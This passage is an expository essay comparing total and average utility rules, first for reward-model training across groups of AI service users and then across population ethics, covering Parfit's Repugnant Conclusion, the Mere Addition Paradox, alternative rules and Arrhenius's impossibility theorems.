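Write E(b) for the total utility of the earlier users when the system behaves in way b, and N(b) for that of the newcomers. Let b₀ be the behaviour that was best for the earlier users. Then

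max over b of [E(b) + N(b)] ≥ E(b₀) + N(b₀) ≥ E(b₀).

The first inequality holds because b₀ is still one of the available behaviours, so the maximum is at least as high as the total b₀ gives. The second holds because N(b₀) is at least zero. The right-hand side is the best total before any new users joined.

The earlier users may still lose. Suppose ten of them get 1 from one response and 0 from another, and thirty newcomers get 0.1 and 0.6. Before the newcomers arrive, the first response is best, with a total of 10. Afterwards, the first response totals 13 and the second totals 18, so a service that maximises the total will switch, and the ten earlier users will get nothing. The proof shows only that the newcomers gain at least as much from a switch as the earlier users lose, here 15 against 10. If the service can tell the two groups apart, it can give each its preferred response, which raises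 the total to 28 and leaves nobody worse off.

The average has no such guarantee. If n users have an average utility of m and k newcomers have an average of v, the new average is

m + (k / (n + k)) · (v − m),

which is below m whenever v is. Even the service that gives both groups their preferred response has an average of 0.7, down from 1.

The first condition fails when the old behaviour harms the newcomers. For example, legal advice that is correct in one country can mislead people in another. If no available behaviour suits both groups, adding the newcomers may lower the best achievable total. The condition can also fail under rules that subtract a critical level from each person's utility, because a newcomer whose utility is slightly above zero may then lower the total.

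### How pooled training can lower the total

The proof concerns the best available behaviour, which pooled training may not find. Suppose a service has 40 users who each get 1 from the first of two responses and 0 from the second. Sixty new users then join, and each gets 0.1 from the first response and 0.2 from the second.

| Situation | Each earlier user | Each newcomer | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
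| First response, before anyone joins | 1 | – | 40 | 1 |
| First response, after 60 join | 1 | 0.1 | 46 | 0.46 |
| Second response, after 60 join | 0 | 0.2 | 12 | 0.12 |

Everyone makes one comparison, and a developer fits one reward model to all 100. The expected share of comparisons that the first response wins is

0.4 · σ(β) + 0.6 · σ(−0.1β).

For β above 10, the first term is practically 0.4, because the earlier users always choose the first response. The sum drops below one half when σ(−0.1β) is less than 1/6, which happens when β exceeds 10 · log 5, or about 16.1. At that point a newcomer chooses the second response five times in six. Above it, the reward model scores the second response higher. If training then moves the language model all the way to the higher-scored response, the total falls from 40 to 12, although keeping the first response would have raised it to 46. (With only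 100 comparisons, chance can decide the outcome when β is near 16. At β = 30 the expected vote is 57 to 43, and the second response nearly always wins.)

With a KL penalty, the total falls less sharply. Suppose the starting model gives both responses equally often and the penalty λ is 0.1. At β = 20, the reward model scores the second response 0.11 higher than the first, so the trained model gives the second response about 76% of the time, and the total is about 20. For very large β, it gives the second response 98% of the time, and the total is under 13.

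A choice sharpness (β) of 16 is fairly demanding, since people must notice a difference of 0.1 most of the time. The same thing can happen at lower values if the newcomers care more. If they get 0.5 from the second response instead of 0.2, the switch happens at a β of about 3.8. The total then falls from 40 to 30, whereas the first response would have given 46.

Adding users can also reverse the loss. If another 30 people with the same utilities as the original 40 join, the first response wins the vote again and the total rises from 12 to 76. Under pooled training, how new users affect the total depends heavily on which side of a vote they join.

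Cardinal feedback would help here. If everyone bids what the better response is worth to them, a least-squares fit gives the average bid, which is (40 × 1 − 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.34 in favour of the first response. No zero point is necessary, because the same 100 people are present whichever response the developer picks. But rescaling the bids can bring the problem back. If each earlier user's bids are all around 1 and each newcomer's are all around 0.1, dividing each person's bids by their typical size makes everyone's preference count as 1. The average becomes (40 − 60) / 100 = −0.2, so the second response wins again. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the newcomers bid low because they care less or only because they have less money.

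### A fixed budget shared by more users

The proof's other condition was that the old behaviour stays available. It may not if newcomers use up computing capacity that earlier users relied on. Suppose that x units of computing give a user a utility of √x, so that the first units help most, and that a service shares 100 units equally among k users. Each user gets 100/k units and a utility of 10/√k, so the total utility is 10√k.

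| Users | Utility of each | Total | Total after a cost of 0.5 per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | −4,000 |

Without the cost, the total rises without limit as users are added, while each user gets less. Neither the total nor the average then seems a sensible goal for a service, because maximising the total means always admitting another user and maximising the average means serving only one.

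The total also grows as users are added if utility is x raised to any other power between 0 and 1, because a unit of computing adds more utility for a user who has less of it. If utility were proportional to x, the total would stay the same for any number of users.

The answer changes if each user gives up 0.5 to use the service, whether in time spent learning the product or in the value of what they would otherwise have used. The total is then 10√k − 0.5k. Its slope, 5/√k − 0.5, is zero at k = 100, where the total peaks at 50 and each user is left with 0.5. Moving the zero point up by 0.5 has the same effect, so an error in placing zero leads to an error in the best size of the service.

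For a general cost c, the total is highest with 25/c² users, each left with a utility of c. Halving the cost quadruples this number. At a cost of 0.05, the total is highest with 10,000 users, who each gain only 0.05. A small cost therefore limits how many users can be added before the total falls, but at that limit the service can be very large and benefit each user very little.

If each user needs a minimum amount of computing, adding users can also eventually lower the total. If 100 units are split equally among k users, and each user's utility from x units is √(x − 1), the first unit brings no benefit and the total is √(k(100 − k)). The total is highest at 50 users, each with a utility of 1.

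The equal split is also a simplification. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) surveyed 306 Americans using hypothetical chatbot plans in which subscribers at $20 a month had unlimited access at busy times and free users had restricted access. Suppose 10 of 100 users pay and share half the computing, and the other 90 share the rest. With the square-root curve and no costs, the total is about 89, compared with 100 for an equal split. Each paying user adds about 2.2 to the total, and each of the others adds about 0.75.

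### Users who rate more count for more

The totals above count each user once, while pooled training counts each comparison once. If user i makes mᵢ comparisons between two responses and chooses the first with probability pᵢ, the reward model fits an overall win rate of

(m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …).

This equals the average over users if everyone makes the same number of comparisons, which Gölz and colleagues assume for simplicity. In a real product, some users rate very often, while many never rate at all. A new user who never rates adds to the total utility of the service but has no influence on the reward model.

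In the example with 40 earlier users and 60 newcomers, the number of comparisons each user makes can determine which response is chosen, even if everyone's utilities stay the same. If the earlier users make two comparisons each and the newcomers one, the first response gets at least 80 of 140 votes at high β, so it remains the chosen response and the total rises to 46. If the newcomers make two each and the earlier users one, the switch to the second response happens at a β of about 7 instead of 16.

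A developer who knows who made each comparison can divide its weight by the total number that person made. Every rater then counts equally, but this adds noise, because a hasty click from someone who made only one comparison weighs as much as a frequent user's whole record. The correction may make little difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computed one of its statistics both per comparison and per annotator, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. But that dataset came from annotators, and users of a consumer product may vary much more in how many comparisons they make.

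A similar imbalance can arise between prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs and a ranking of four gives 6, so without a correction the first prompt has six times the weight of the second. If some users' prompts get longer rankings than others', those users' needs have more influence on the reward model.

Quality filters also affect whose preferences count. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from a product's own users and keeping only the labels of attentive ones. To find them, it shows users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, since attentive users are expected to favour the stronger one more often. This should remove a lot of random clicking, but it could also remove users who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style or see little difference between the two.

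Wojtowicz and colleagues use one set of numbers to describe who labels which comparisons and another, the welfare weights, to set how much each person should count. A developer can then give everyone equal weight, however often they rate. The welfare weights add up to 1, so a newcomer can get a positive weight only if someone else's weight shrinks. This constraint doesn't change which model is best for a given group of users. But when the group grows, it makes their measure of social welfare behave like an average, which can fall when the newcomers gain less than the people already there.

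## Parfit's thought experiments and the rules proposed in reply

The conflict between total and average utility long predates reward models. It arises in population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people live. Utilities there measure whole lives, and zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) traces the problem back to Henry Sidgwick, who noted that on utilitarian principles a population should keep growing past the point where average happiness is highest. The modern debate starts from cases that Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

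### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit imagines two outcomes, A and B, that different rates of population growth might produce after three centuries. B has twice as many people as A, all of them worse off than anyone in A. Their schools are more crowded, and they have more pollution and less natural beauty, but each life is still more than half as good as a life in A. The total rule ranks B above A because B contains more of what makes life worth living, just as two bottles, each more than half full, hold more than one full bottle.

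Some people can accept that, but the same reasoning ranks a still larger and poorer C above B, and so on down to Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If A has ten billion people at a utility of 100, a population at a utility of 1 has the higher total once it exceeds a trillion people. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit took as a strong reason to resist the total rule. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem arises not just for utilitarians but for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

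One objection is that nobody could ever face a choice between A and Z, because spreading finite resources so thinly would not produce the greatest total. Parfit replies that this impossibility is only technical. He contrasts Z with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising the total means giving it everything. Such a being would need a life millions of times better than any we know, which we can't really imagine. To imagine Z, we only have to picture a life barely worth living and suppose that there are very many such lives.

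Defenders of the total rule answer that we are bad at imagining "very many". In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) grants that people misjudge large numbers in other cases, such as when judging what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but he thinks we still understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough. His point about understanding is fair, but it doesn't show that the belief is free of the same error.

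Other defenders, including J. L. Mackie and Torbjörn Tännsjö, say that we picture the lives in Z wrongly, and that a life barely worth living may be much like a normal privileged one, which would make Z less alarming. How alarming Z seems depends heavily on the version. Parfit distinguishes one where people live for a single happy day, one where great goods barely outweigh great evils, and a drab one with almost nothing good or bad in it. He bases his argument on the drab version and supposes that its inhabitants are psychologically much simpler than us, since people like us could find something worthwhile in even a very deprived life.

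### The Mere Addition Paradox

The problem remains even if we reject the total rule, because Parfit has a second argument that never adds up utilities across populations of different sizes. This argument compares A and B with a third population, A+. The numbers here are assumed, but they fit his description.

| Population | Lives | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, 10 billion at 50 | 75 |
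| B | 20 billion at 80 | 80 |

A+ is A plus ten billion extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. Parfit calls this mere addition. He places the extra people across an ocean that nobody has yet crossed, so neither group knows of the other. Anyone who thinks A+ is worse than A must think it would have been better if the extra people had never lived, even though their lives are good for them and harm nobody.

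Suppose that A+ changes into B through a slow natural process. The same twenty billion people live in both. The better-off half lose 20 each and the worse-off half gain 30 each, so the total and the average rise and inequality disappears. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement would have to hold what Parfit calls the Elitist View, that the fate of the best-off matters more than the fate of the worst-off.

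So A+ is not worse than A, and B is better than A+. Yet most people who compare only A and B think that B is worse. If A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ must be worse than A, so these three beliefs cannot all be true.

Some critics suspect a trick, since the original people end up worse off in B. Parfit therefore restates the case as history, supposing that the world was in state A+ in the ninth century and never changed into B. He asks whether it was bad that the second group lived, and whether a change into B would have been an improvement. His answers are the same as before, and in this version the second group's existence harmed nobody.

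Another suggestion is that A+ is worse than A only if it could have turned into B. Parfit accepts that what a person ought to do can depend on the other available options, but he doesn't see how a third outcome that never happens could affect which of two outcomes is better. His reply is weaker when someone is choosing between outcomes. In Rendall's version, from *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, you decide whether to populate a second continent and can then redistribute between the two, so the later options are part of the decision.

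If A+ is better than A, then B is better than A, and the same two steps lead from B to C and eventually to Z. If A+ is merely not worse than A, the argument stops early, because "not worse than" does not carry over from one pair to the next. C may be not worse than B, and B not worse than A, while C is worse than A. Similarly, a judge of a literary prize may find a novelist neither better nor worse than either of two poets, and still think one poet slightly better than the other.

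A later version blocks this escape by also improving the lives of the original people. Parfit starts with some number of people at a well-being level of 100. He raises them to 101 and adds a million times as many others at 95. He thinks we cannot defensibly deny that this is better. Then he puts everyone at 99, which makes the total well-being of the same people larger and its distribution more equal. So a huge population at 99 is better than the original one at 100. Repeating the argument leads to 98, 97 and finally to lives barely worth living.

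### Total, average and minimum applied to lives

The populations A, A+ and Z from the start of the report can also represent people's lives. A has ten people with a welfare of 9, A+ adds 990 others at 0.05, and Z has a thousand people at 0.2.

| Rule | Value of a population | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | sum of utilities | 90 | 139.5 | 200 |
| Average | sum divided by number of lives | 9 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
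| Minimum | lowest utility | 9 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | sum of (utility − 0.5) | 85 | −360.5 | −300 |
| Diminishing value | average × f(number of lives) | 86.1 | 13.9 | 20.0 |

Here f is a function that levels off as numbers grow. None of the four alternatives to the total rule ranks Z first, but all of them rank A+ last, so this mere addition is a change for the worse by each of these rules.

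The total rule is based on the idea that adding a good life is good, however many there already are. But it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A forum post, *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, describes a harsher version, in which the larger population counts as better even if it also contains far more suffering people than the smaller one contains happy people. For example, 1,000 lives at −9 and 50,000 at 0.2 have a total of 1,000, compared with 90 for A.

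Parfit thinks the average rule fails badly when the number of lives varies, though it appeals to people who care about how well lives go and see no reason to create more of them. If Adam and Eve had wonderful lives, the rule implies that it would be worse if a billion billion other people also existed and had lives nearly as good. The rule also makes the value of having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives are part of the average. Parfit objects that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to the decision to have a child.

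The average rule is worse if it counts only people alive after we act, because killing everyone but the happiest would then count as an improvement. In Parfit's Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and their tormentors truthfully promise to make any children they have suffer slightly less. If the average is −9.9 and a child would live at −9, having the child raises the average, so under this rule they should have the child.

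The minimum rule has a good rationale in a fixed population, because raising the minimum makes somebody better off. When the population can vary, the minimum can also rise because some people with worthwhile lives never exist. Parfit imagines that a disease leaves only the French with descendants, who are much worse off than they would have been if other nations had survived. If the poorest of those other nations would have been even poorer, the minimum rule ranks the future with only the French higher.

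### Critical levels and the Sadistic Conclusion

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defended a rule that keeps the sum but subtracts a critical level c from each life. The value of n lives is

sum of (u − c) = total − c·n.

An added life improves the outcome only if its utility exceeds c. Under this rule, unlike the average rule, the Egyptians are irrelevant, because a life's contribution doesn't depend on who else exists. In the table, each of the 990 extra lives in A+ subtracts 0.45, which takes the value from 85 to −360.5. In Z, each life subtracts 0.3.

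The Repugnant Conclusion returns in a weaker form just above the critical level. A population of 851 lives at 0.6 has a value of 85.1, slightly more than A. If c is high enough, lives just above it are decent, which makes the result easier to accept. John Broome supposes that they would be reasonably good. But raising c also makes more lives count against an outcome even though they are good for the people living them.

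This has an ugly consequence, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add lives with negative utility than lives with positive utility. Suppose we start from A and can add either one life at −9 or 990 lives at 0.05. With a critical level of 0.5, adding the life at −9 lowers the value from 85 to 75.5, and adding the 990 lives lowers it to −360.5. It takes only 22 lives at 0.05 to lower the value more than the life at −9 does.

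The average rule has the same problem. Adding one life at −9 gives an average of 81/11, or about 7.4, while adding 990 lives at 0.05 gives 0.14. Even three lives at 0.05 lower the average to 6.9. The total rule reverses the ranking, with totals of 81 and 139.5. It never implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding positive numbers always gives a larger sum than adding negative ones.

Parfit thinks the name is unfair, since people who hold critical-level views would regret that anyone suffered. He still rejects the views, saying he can't see how they could be true.

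A milder version counts lives between zero and the threshold as neutral, so merely adding such lives makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The idea goes back to Gregory Kavka, and Parfit explored it as the Valueless Level. But if these lives had no value at all, it would not matter whether they were nearly good or barely worth living, so Parfit adds a separate claim that quality of life always matters.

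Even so, suppose that in every future generation there is one person with a terrible life for every ten billion whose lives are slightly below the threshold. The ten billion add no value, and the suffering counts in full, so it would be better if nobody lived in the future. Lowering the threshold makes this less absurd but moves the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Lives that count for less as numbers grow

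Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng proposed compromises in the 1980s between the total and the average. In the simplest form, as Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, state it, the value of n lives is

average utility × f(n),

where f grows with n, but ever more slowly and only up to a limit. On this view Noah had a much stronger reason to have children after the Flood than we have today.

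For the table, the first life counts as 1 and each further one as 99% of the one before, so f(n) = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, with n terms. Ten lives count as 9.56, a thousand as just under 100, and no number as more than 100. The value of Z therefore cannot exceed 20, however many people it contains, so it cannot overtake A. But the rule still implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding one life at −9 to A leaves a value of 77.1, while adding the 990 lives at 0.05 leaves 13.9.

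The limit causes another problem when lives are terrible. If everybody lives at −9, the value can never fall below −900, so once there are many such lives, another one makes almost no difference. Parfit finds this indefensible, because each extra person's agony is just as bad however many others are in agony.

One might therefore limit only the value of good lives. Parfit considered a theory that applied such a limit separately to each period of history, and found that it led to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose good lives can add at most 1,000 in any century, each wretched life subtracts 1, and one person in a million is wretched. If two billion people live in one century, 2,000 of them are wretched, so the total value is at most −1,000. If the same people live ten million at a time over 200 centuries, each century can be worth up to 990. Whether their existence is very good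 or very bad then depends only on when they live, so Parfit gave up the limit.

Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber's more recent rule instead discounts lives by rank, giving the worst-off life the greatest weight, the next slightly less, and so on. With weights of 0.99, 0.99² and so on, A scores 85.2, A+ scores 5.0 and Z scores 19.8. The ten excellent lives in A+ add only 0.004 to its score, because 990 people rank below them.

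### Views on which quantity cannot make up for quality

Another reply, which Parfit called the Lexical View, is that every good life adds value, but no number of low-quality lives can match one high-quality life. This view can't be expressed by giving each life a single number and adding them up, because any positive number, added enough times, eventually exceeds any other.

This view can give each population two totals, one for lives of the higher kind and one for lives of the lower kind, comparing the second totals only if the first are equal. If lives at 9 are of the higher kind and those at 0.05 and 0.2 are of the lower kind, A scores (90, 0), A+ scores (90, 49.5) and Z scores (0, 200). The ranking from best to worst is A+, A, Z. Unlike the earlier rules that put Z below A, this view counts mere addition as an improvement. It rejects the step from A+ to Z, in which ten excellent lives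 fall from 9 to 0.2 so that 990 others can rise from 0.05 to 0.2.

Parfit makes that rejection plausible with a similar case. In one world, some people have a welfare level of 200 and a million times as many have a level of 1. In the other, all of them have a level of 2. The second world has a larger total that is more equally distributed, but he supposes that it has no art, science or deep love. He thinks the second world could be worse even if someone choosing between them ought to bring it about for the sake of the many who gain.

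The difficulty is that the line must fall between two nearly identical kinds of life. Kinds of life can be arranged in a long series from excellent to drab, each very slightly worse than the one before. If at every step a large enough number of the slightly worse lives could outweigh the better ones, the steps would lead to Z. Avoiding Z therefore requires a step at which no number is large enough. Arrhenius gives an example with days. If some number of wonderful days is better than any number of dull ones, then somewhere between them are two kinds of day, differing perhaps by one pinprick, where some number of the first is better than any number of the second.

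Parfit answers that such comparisons are imprecise. A life as a doctor may be neither better nor worse than a life as a fairly successful writer, and this may remain true if the writer is slightly more successful. In the same way, a much larger population with slightly worse lives would be neither better nor worse than the original. Z can therefore be worse than A even if there is no sharp line anywhere between them.

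This works well against a simple chain of small losses. But to block the argument that goes from 100 to a mixture of 101 and 95 and then to 99, Parfit must deny that raising a million people from 95 to 99 outweighs lowering one from 101 to 99. He admits that this denial is implausible in itself, but defends it by arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion is even harder to believe. Philosophers who don't share that intuition have little reason to agree with him.

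### Person-affecting views

Jan Narveson and others start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In a strict version, existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, so we should ignore the welfare of anyone who lives in only one of the two outcomes being compared. This view is appealing because, if nobody is deprived by not being born, it seems odd to make existing lives worse in order to create new ones.

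Suppose the ten people in A also live in A+ and Z. Moving from A to A+ affects none of them, so the two are equally good. Each of them loses 8.8 in moving from A to Z, so Z is worse than A. But the same thousand people live in A+ and Z, and moving from A+ to Z gives them a total net gain of 60.5, so Z is better than A+ if we add up gains and losses. These rankings are circular, since A is better than Z, Z is better than A+, and A+ is as good as A.

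Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels in population ethics, respond to circles like this by giving up the transitivity of "better than", the principle that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. This is a drastic step, because every option may then be worse than some other, which gives no guidance on what to choose. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) encodes the mere addition argument for a computer theorem prover and finds that some weaker forms of transitivity avoid the contradiction in its system, so one might be able to weaken the principle instead of abandoning it.

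Person-affecting views also face a problem when the choice determines who will exist. McMahan (2013) supposes that an act will lead to the birth of either one person who lives to 80 or a different person who lives to 60. Both would be equally well off while alive, and nobody else would be affected. The first outcome seems better, although it is better for nobody. Parfit likewise expects most of us to believe that if more people will exist, it is better if they are the people who would have better lives. And if A and Z contain entirely different people, the strict view gives no basis for judging Z worse.

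Ignoring possible people has a result that is even harder to accept when the added lives are bad. Adding someone at −9 to A would count as an improvement if it made the original ten slightly better off. Variants of this rule count only people who are alive now, or only those who will exist whatever we do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they have similar problems. Less strict interpretations can avoid some of these problems, but only by implying the Repugnant Conclusion again.

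### When many other people already exist

The comparison of A and Z has so far assumed that no one else exists. In any real choice, a great many lives stay the same whatever we do, including those of everyone who has already died. This background population doesn't change how a rule based on sums ranks the options, because it adds the same amount to both sides. It can change the ranking under the average rule, and Tarsney and Thomas proved that a large enough background makes the average rule behave like a sum.

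Suppose that N people have an average utility of m and we add one person at w. The average changes by

(N·m + w)/(N + 1) − m = (w − m)/(N + 1).

So the addition is good if w is above the background average m and bad if it is below, which means m acts as a critical level. Adding k people with an average utility of v changes the overall average by k(v − m)/(N + k). When N is far larger than k, the denominator is close to N whichever group we add, so the ranking of groups depends on k(v − m). This is the sum of (utility − m) over the added people, which is what the critical-level rule maximises when c = m.

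Tarsney and Thomas also calculated how large the background must be. Let V(X) be the sum of (utility − m) over a group X, let n(X) be its size, and suppose that V(X) is higher than V(Y). The average rule then ranks adding X above adding Y whenever

N > (n(X)·V(Y) − n(Y)·V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

If Z is X, A is Y, and the background average is zero, the threshold is (1,000 × 90 − 10 × 200)/(200 − 90) = 800. With more than 800 background lives, the average rule ranks adding the thousand drab lives above adding the ten excellent ones. If the background average is 0.1, it does so only with more than 8,000 background lives. If the background average is above about 0.11, adding A always ranks first. So the average rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion here only if the background is small or its average is high enough.

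The diminishing-value rules behave the same way when the background is large, because f is then close to its limit and hardly changes. They have no general threshold, since f can approach its limit arbitrarily slowly. Rules that penalise inequality also come to resemble sums, typically with extra weight on gains to worse-off people.

This matters for practical choices about the future. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at a utility of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create a number of new people at 1.5. The average rule favours the first option however many people we could create, since the second always leaves the average below 1.5. Now add a trillion background lives averaging zero. Raising everyone to 2 gives an average of about 0.02, while creating a hundred billion people gives about 0.14, so the rule favours creating them.

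Whether the actual background is that large depends on who is counted in it. Tarsney and Thomas include past people, animals and any distant life, and argue that the background is at least substantially larger than the present human population. Earth has recently held trillions of vertebrates at any one time, and far more insects. Someone who gives animals little weight will get a smaller number, and versions of the average rule that count only future lives leave out the past. Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge that these versions challenge their argument.

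Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, argue that economists have defined the Repugnant Conclusion too narrowly by leaving out unaffected lives. Under their wider definition, a rule implies the Repugnant Conclusion if it leads to the repugnant choice when some background population of unaffected lives is included, and the average rule meets this condition. They then widen the definition again, to include trade-offs within a population of fixed size, and prove that every rule in a very broad class implies some version of the Repugnant Conclusion. They conclude that avoiding it is no basis for choosing between rules. A defender of the average rule can reply that requiring only one such background is too weak a test, and that preferring drab lives only where the average is very low is less objectionable than preferring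 them everywhere. This reply addresses only the Repugnant Conclusion, and other proofs show that no rule can meet every plausible demand at once.

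## Impossibility theorems in population ethics

The shortest of these proofs uses only three premises and three populations. Population A has ten lives at welfare level 9, A+ has the same ten lives plus 990 at 0.05, and Z has a thousand lives at 0.2. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has to give up at least one of the premises. Many philosophers give up the premise that adding good lives never makes things worse, but Gustaf Arrhenius later proved theorems that reach a contradiction without it.

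### The three-premise proof

The first premise is that mere addition always leaves a population at least as good as it was before. The equality premise is that, of two populations of the same size, one where everybody is equally well off is better than one with inequality and lower total and average well-being. Transitivity, in the form the proof needs, means that if X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as W, then X is better than W.

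1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds 990 lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, because both contain a thousand people and Z has perfect equality, a higher total (200 against 139.5) and a higher average (0.2 against 0.14).
3. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

The same steps work for other numbers. A population starts with n people at a high level h, and m people are added at ε/2, where ε is any level barely above zero. If m is larger than 2n(h − ε)/ε, the average falls below ε, so a population of the same total size with everyone at ε would be better. For ten billion people at 100 and an ε of 1, just under two trillion extra people are enough.

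In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius credits the informal argument to a 1989 paper by Ng and a formal proof of a similar result to Blackorby and Donaldson. The philosopher Michael Huemer's Benign Addition Proof, from *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), is a version in which the existing people also gain, as they do in Parfit's step from 100 to 101. Suppose the ten people in A rise from 9 to 9.1 while 990 others join at 0.05. The total is 140.5, so Z is still better by the equality premise. Someone who considers mere addition neutral may find this change an improvement, since ten people gain and nobody loses.

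The average, critical-level and diminishing-value rules all reject mere addition. Ng recommends rejecting it to anyone who cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit had some sympathy with rejecting it when the added lives are very poor. Arrhenius quotes a referee report in which Parfit wrote that most people find it easy to believe that A+ is worse than A if the extra lives are only just worth living.

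In 1991, Theodore Sider constructed a rule that keeps mere addition and gives up the equality premise instead. It sorts the lives with positive utility from best to worst, counts the best one in full, and multiplies the weight by a constant k below 1 for each life further down. With k = 0.99, A scores 86.1, A+ scores 90.6 and Z scores 20.0, so Z comes last and mere addition is a slight improvement. However, the rule favours people who are well off. With k = 0.9, a person at 14.8 and another at 5 together score 19.3, while two people at 10 score only 19.0. Because of results like this, Sider did not endorse the rule.

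The Lexical View also rejects the equality premise. Temkin and Rachels reject transitivity, while Huemer and Tännsjö accept all three premises and the conclusion.

### A theorem without mere addition

Mere addition is probably the easiest of the three premises to doubt, so Arrhenius looked for conditions that its critics would accept. His 2000 theorem replaces it with several weaker principles, one of which rules out the Sadistic Conclusion. The theorem still uses a form of the equality premise and assumes that any two populations can be ranked.

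Arrhenius's later theorems need neither. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (Thomas 2016) gives short proofs of six theorems, and the fourth shows that the five conditions in this table cannot all hold. Utilities here run in small steps from −100, terrible suffering, to 100, an excellent life. Lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. Thomas compares one step to the welfare someone gets from a gram of chocolate, so a realistic scale would have far more levels.

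| Condition | What it requires | Views that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | Of two populations of the same size, one with perfect equality is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. | Strict person-affecting views, if the populations contain different people |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Lowering one person by one step is acceptable if it raises enough others from barely good lives to excellent ones. | Minimum rule |
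| Non-Elitism | Lowering one better-off person by one step is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level. | Sider's rule, Lexical View |
| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of terrible lives, adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good. | Average, critical-level and diminishing-value rules |
| Quality Addition | Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones. | Total rule |

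Weak Non-Sadism replaces mere addition and requires much less. A critic of mere addition may think that adding a million drab lives is bad. To reject Weak Non-Sadism as well, the critic must think that, for any number of people who would suffer terribly, there is some number of people with good lives whose addition would be worse than adding the people who suffer.

The proof is a chain of five populations, each at least as good as the one before. The numbers here are the smallest for which every exchange is acceptable under the total rule. Giving more weight to suffering or equality would require more people, but the conditions guarantee that some finite number is enough.

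| | Population | Change from the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 at 100, 3 at 3 | – |
| 2 | 12 at 100, 1 at −100 | Two people rise from 3 to 100 and one falls from 3 to −100 (General Non-Extreme Priority) |
| 3 | 12 at 100, 1,176 at 1 | Good lives replace the terrible one (Weak Non-Sadism) |
| 4 | 1,188 at 2 | Twelve people fall from 100 to 2 and 1,176 rise from 1 to 2 (Non-Elitism) |
| 5 | 1,188 at 3 | Everyone gains (Egalitarian Dominance) |

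The last population is strictly better than the first, and both contain three people at 3. So if those three exist anyway, adding ten excellent lives is worse than adding 1,185 lives at 3. The same argument works for any number of excellent lives added to the same three people, which contradicts Quality Addition.

The proof builds its two large exchanges from small ones. A fall from 3 to −100 takes 103 steps, and each is acceptable if enough other people rise to 100. The number of people grows much faster in the fall from 100 to 2, because everyone who has risen must also take the next step down. Even if raising one person were enough to justify each step, the construction would need about 3 × 10²⁹ people to bring one person down 98 steps, while the total rule would need only 98 others.

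This theorem is stronger than the three-premise proof because rejecting mere addition no longer avoids the problem. It also needs only an ordering of lives from worse to better, without totals or averages. It does assume more in one respect, because Quality Addition must hold regardless of who else exists, while the Repugnant Conclusion compares whole populations.

*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces Quality Addition with a weaker condition, because some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. The total rule violates this condition too. It requires only that, whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

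Thomas found a mistake in the proof of this theorem. The proof needs extra excellent lives to make up for the terrible ones, and it treats these extra lives as part of the existing population. How many it needs depends on the number of terrible lives, but the condition allows that number to depend on the existing population, so the argument is circular. The conditions do imply something slightly weaker. For any amount of terrible suffering, there is an existing population to which it would be better to add that suffering and enough barely good lives than to add any given number of excellent lives. Thomas considers this almost as repugnant, but admits that the difference is hard to understand.

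### People whom the choice does not affect

Quality Addition and Spears and Budolfson's wider definition of the Repugnant Conclusion both take into account people who exist whatever we choose. Spears and Budolfson use this definition to show that rules thought to avoid the conclusion do not. Their first theorem covers rules that rank populations by size and a single representative utility, which is the utility level everyone could share without making the population better or worse. For the average rule, this is average utility. The theorem assumes that a fixed group affects representative utility less and less as more people join at some other level, and that a population is better if it is larger and has a higher, positive representative utility.

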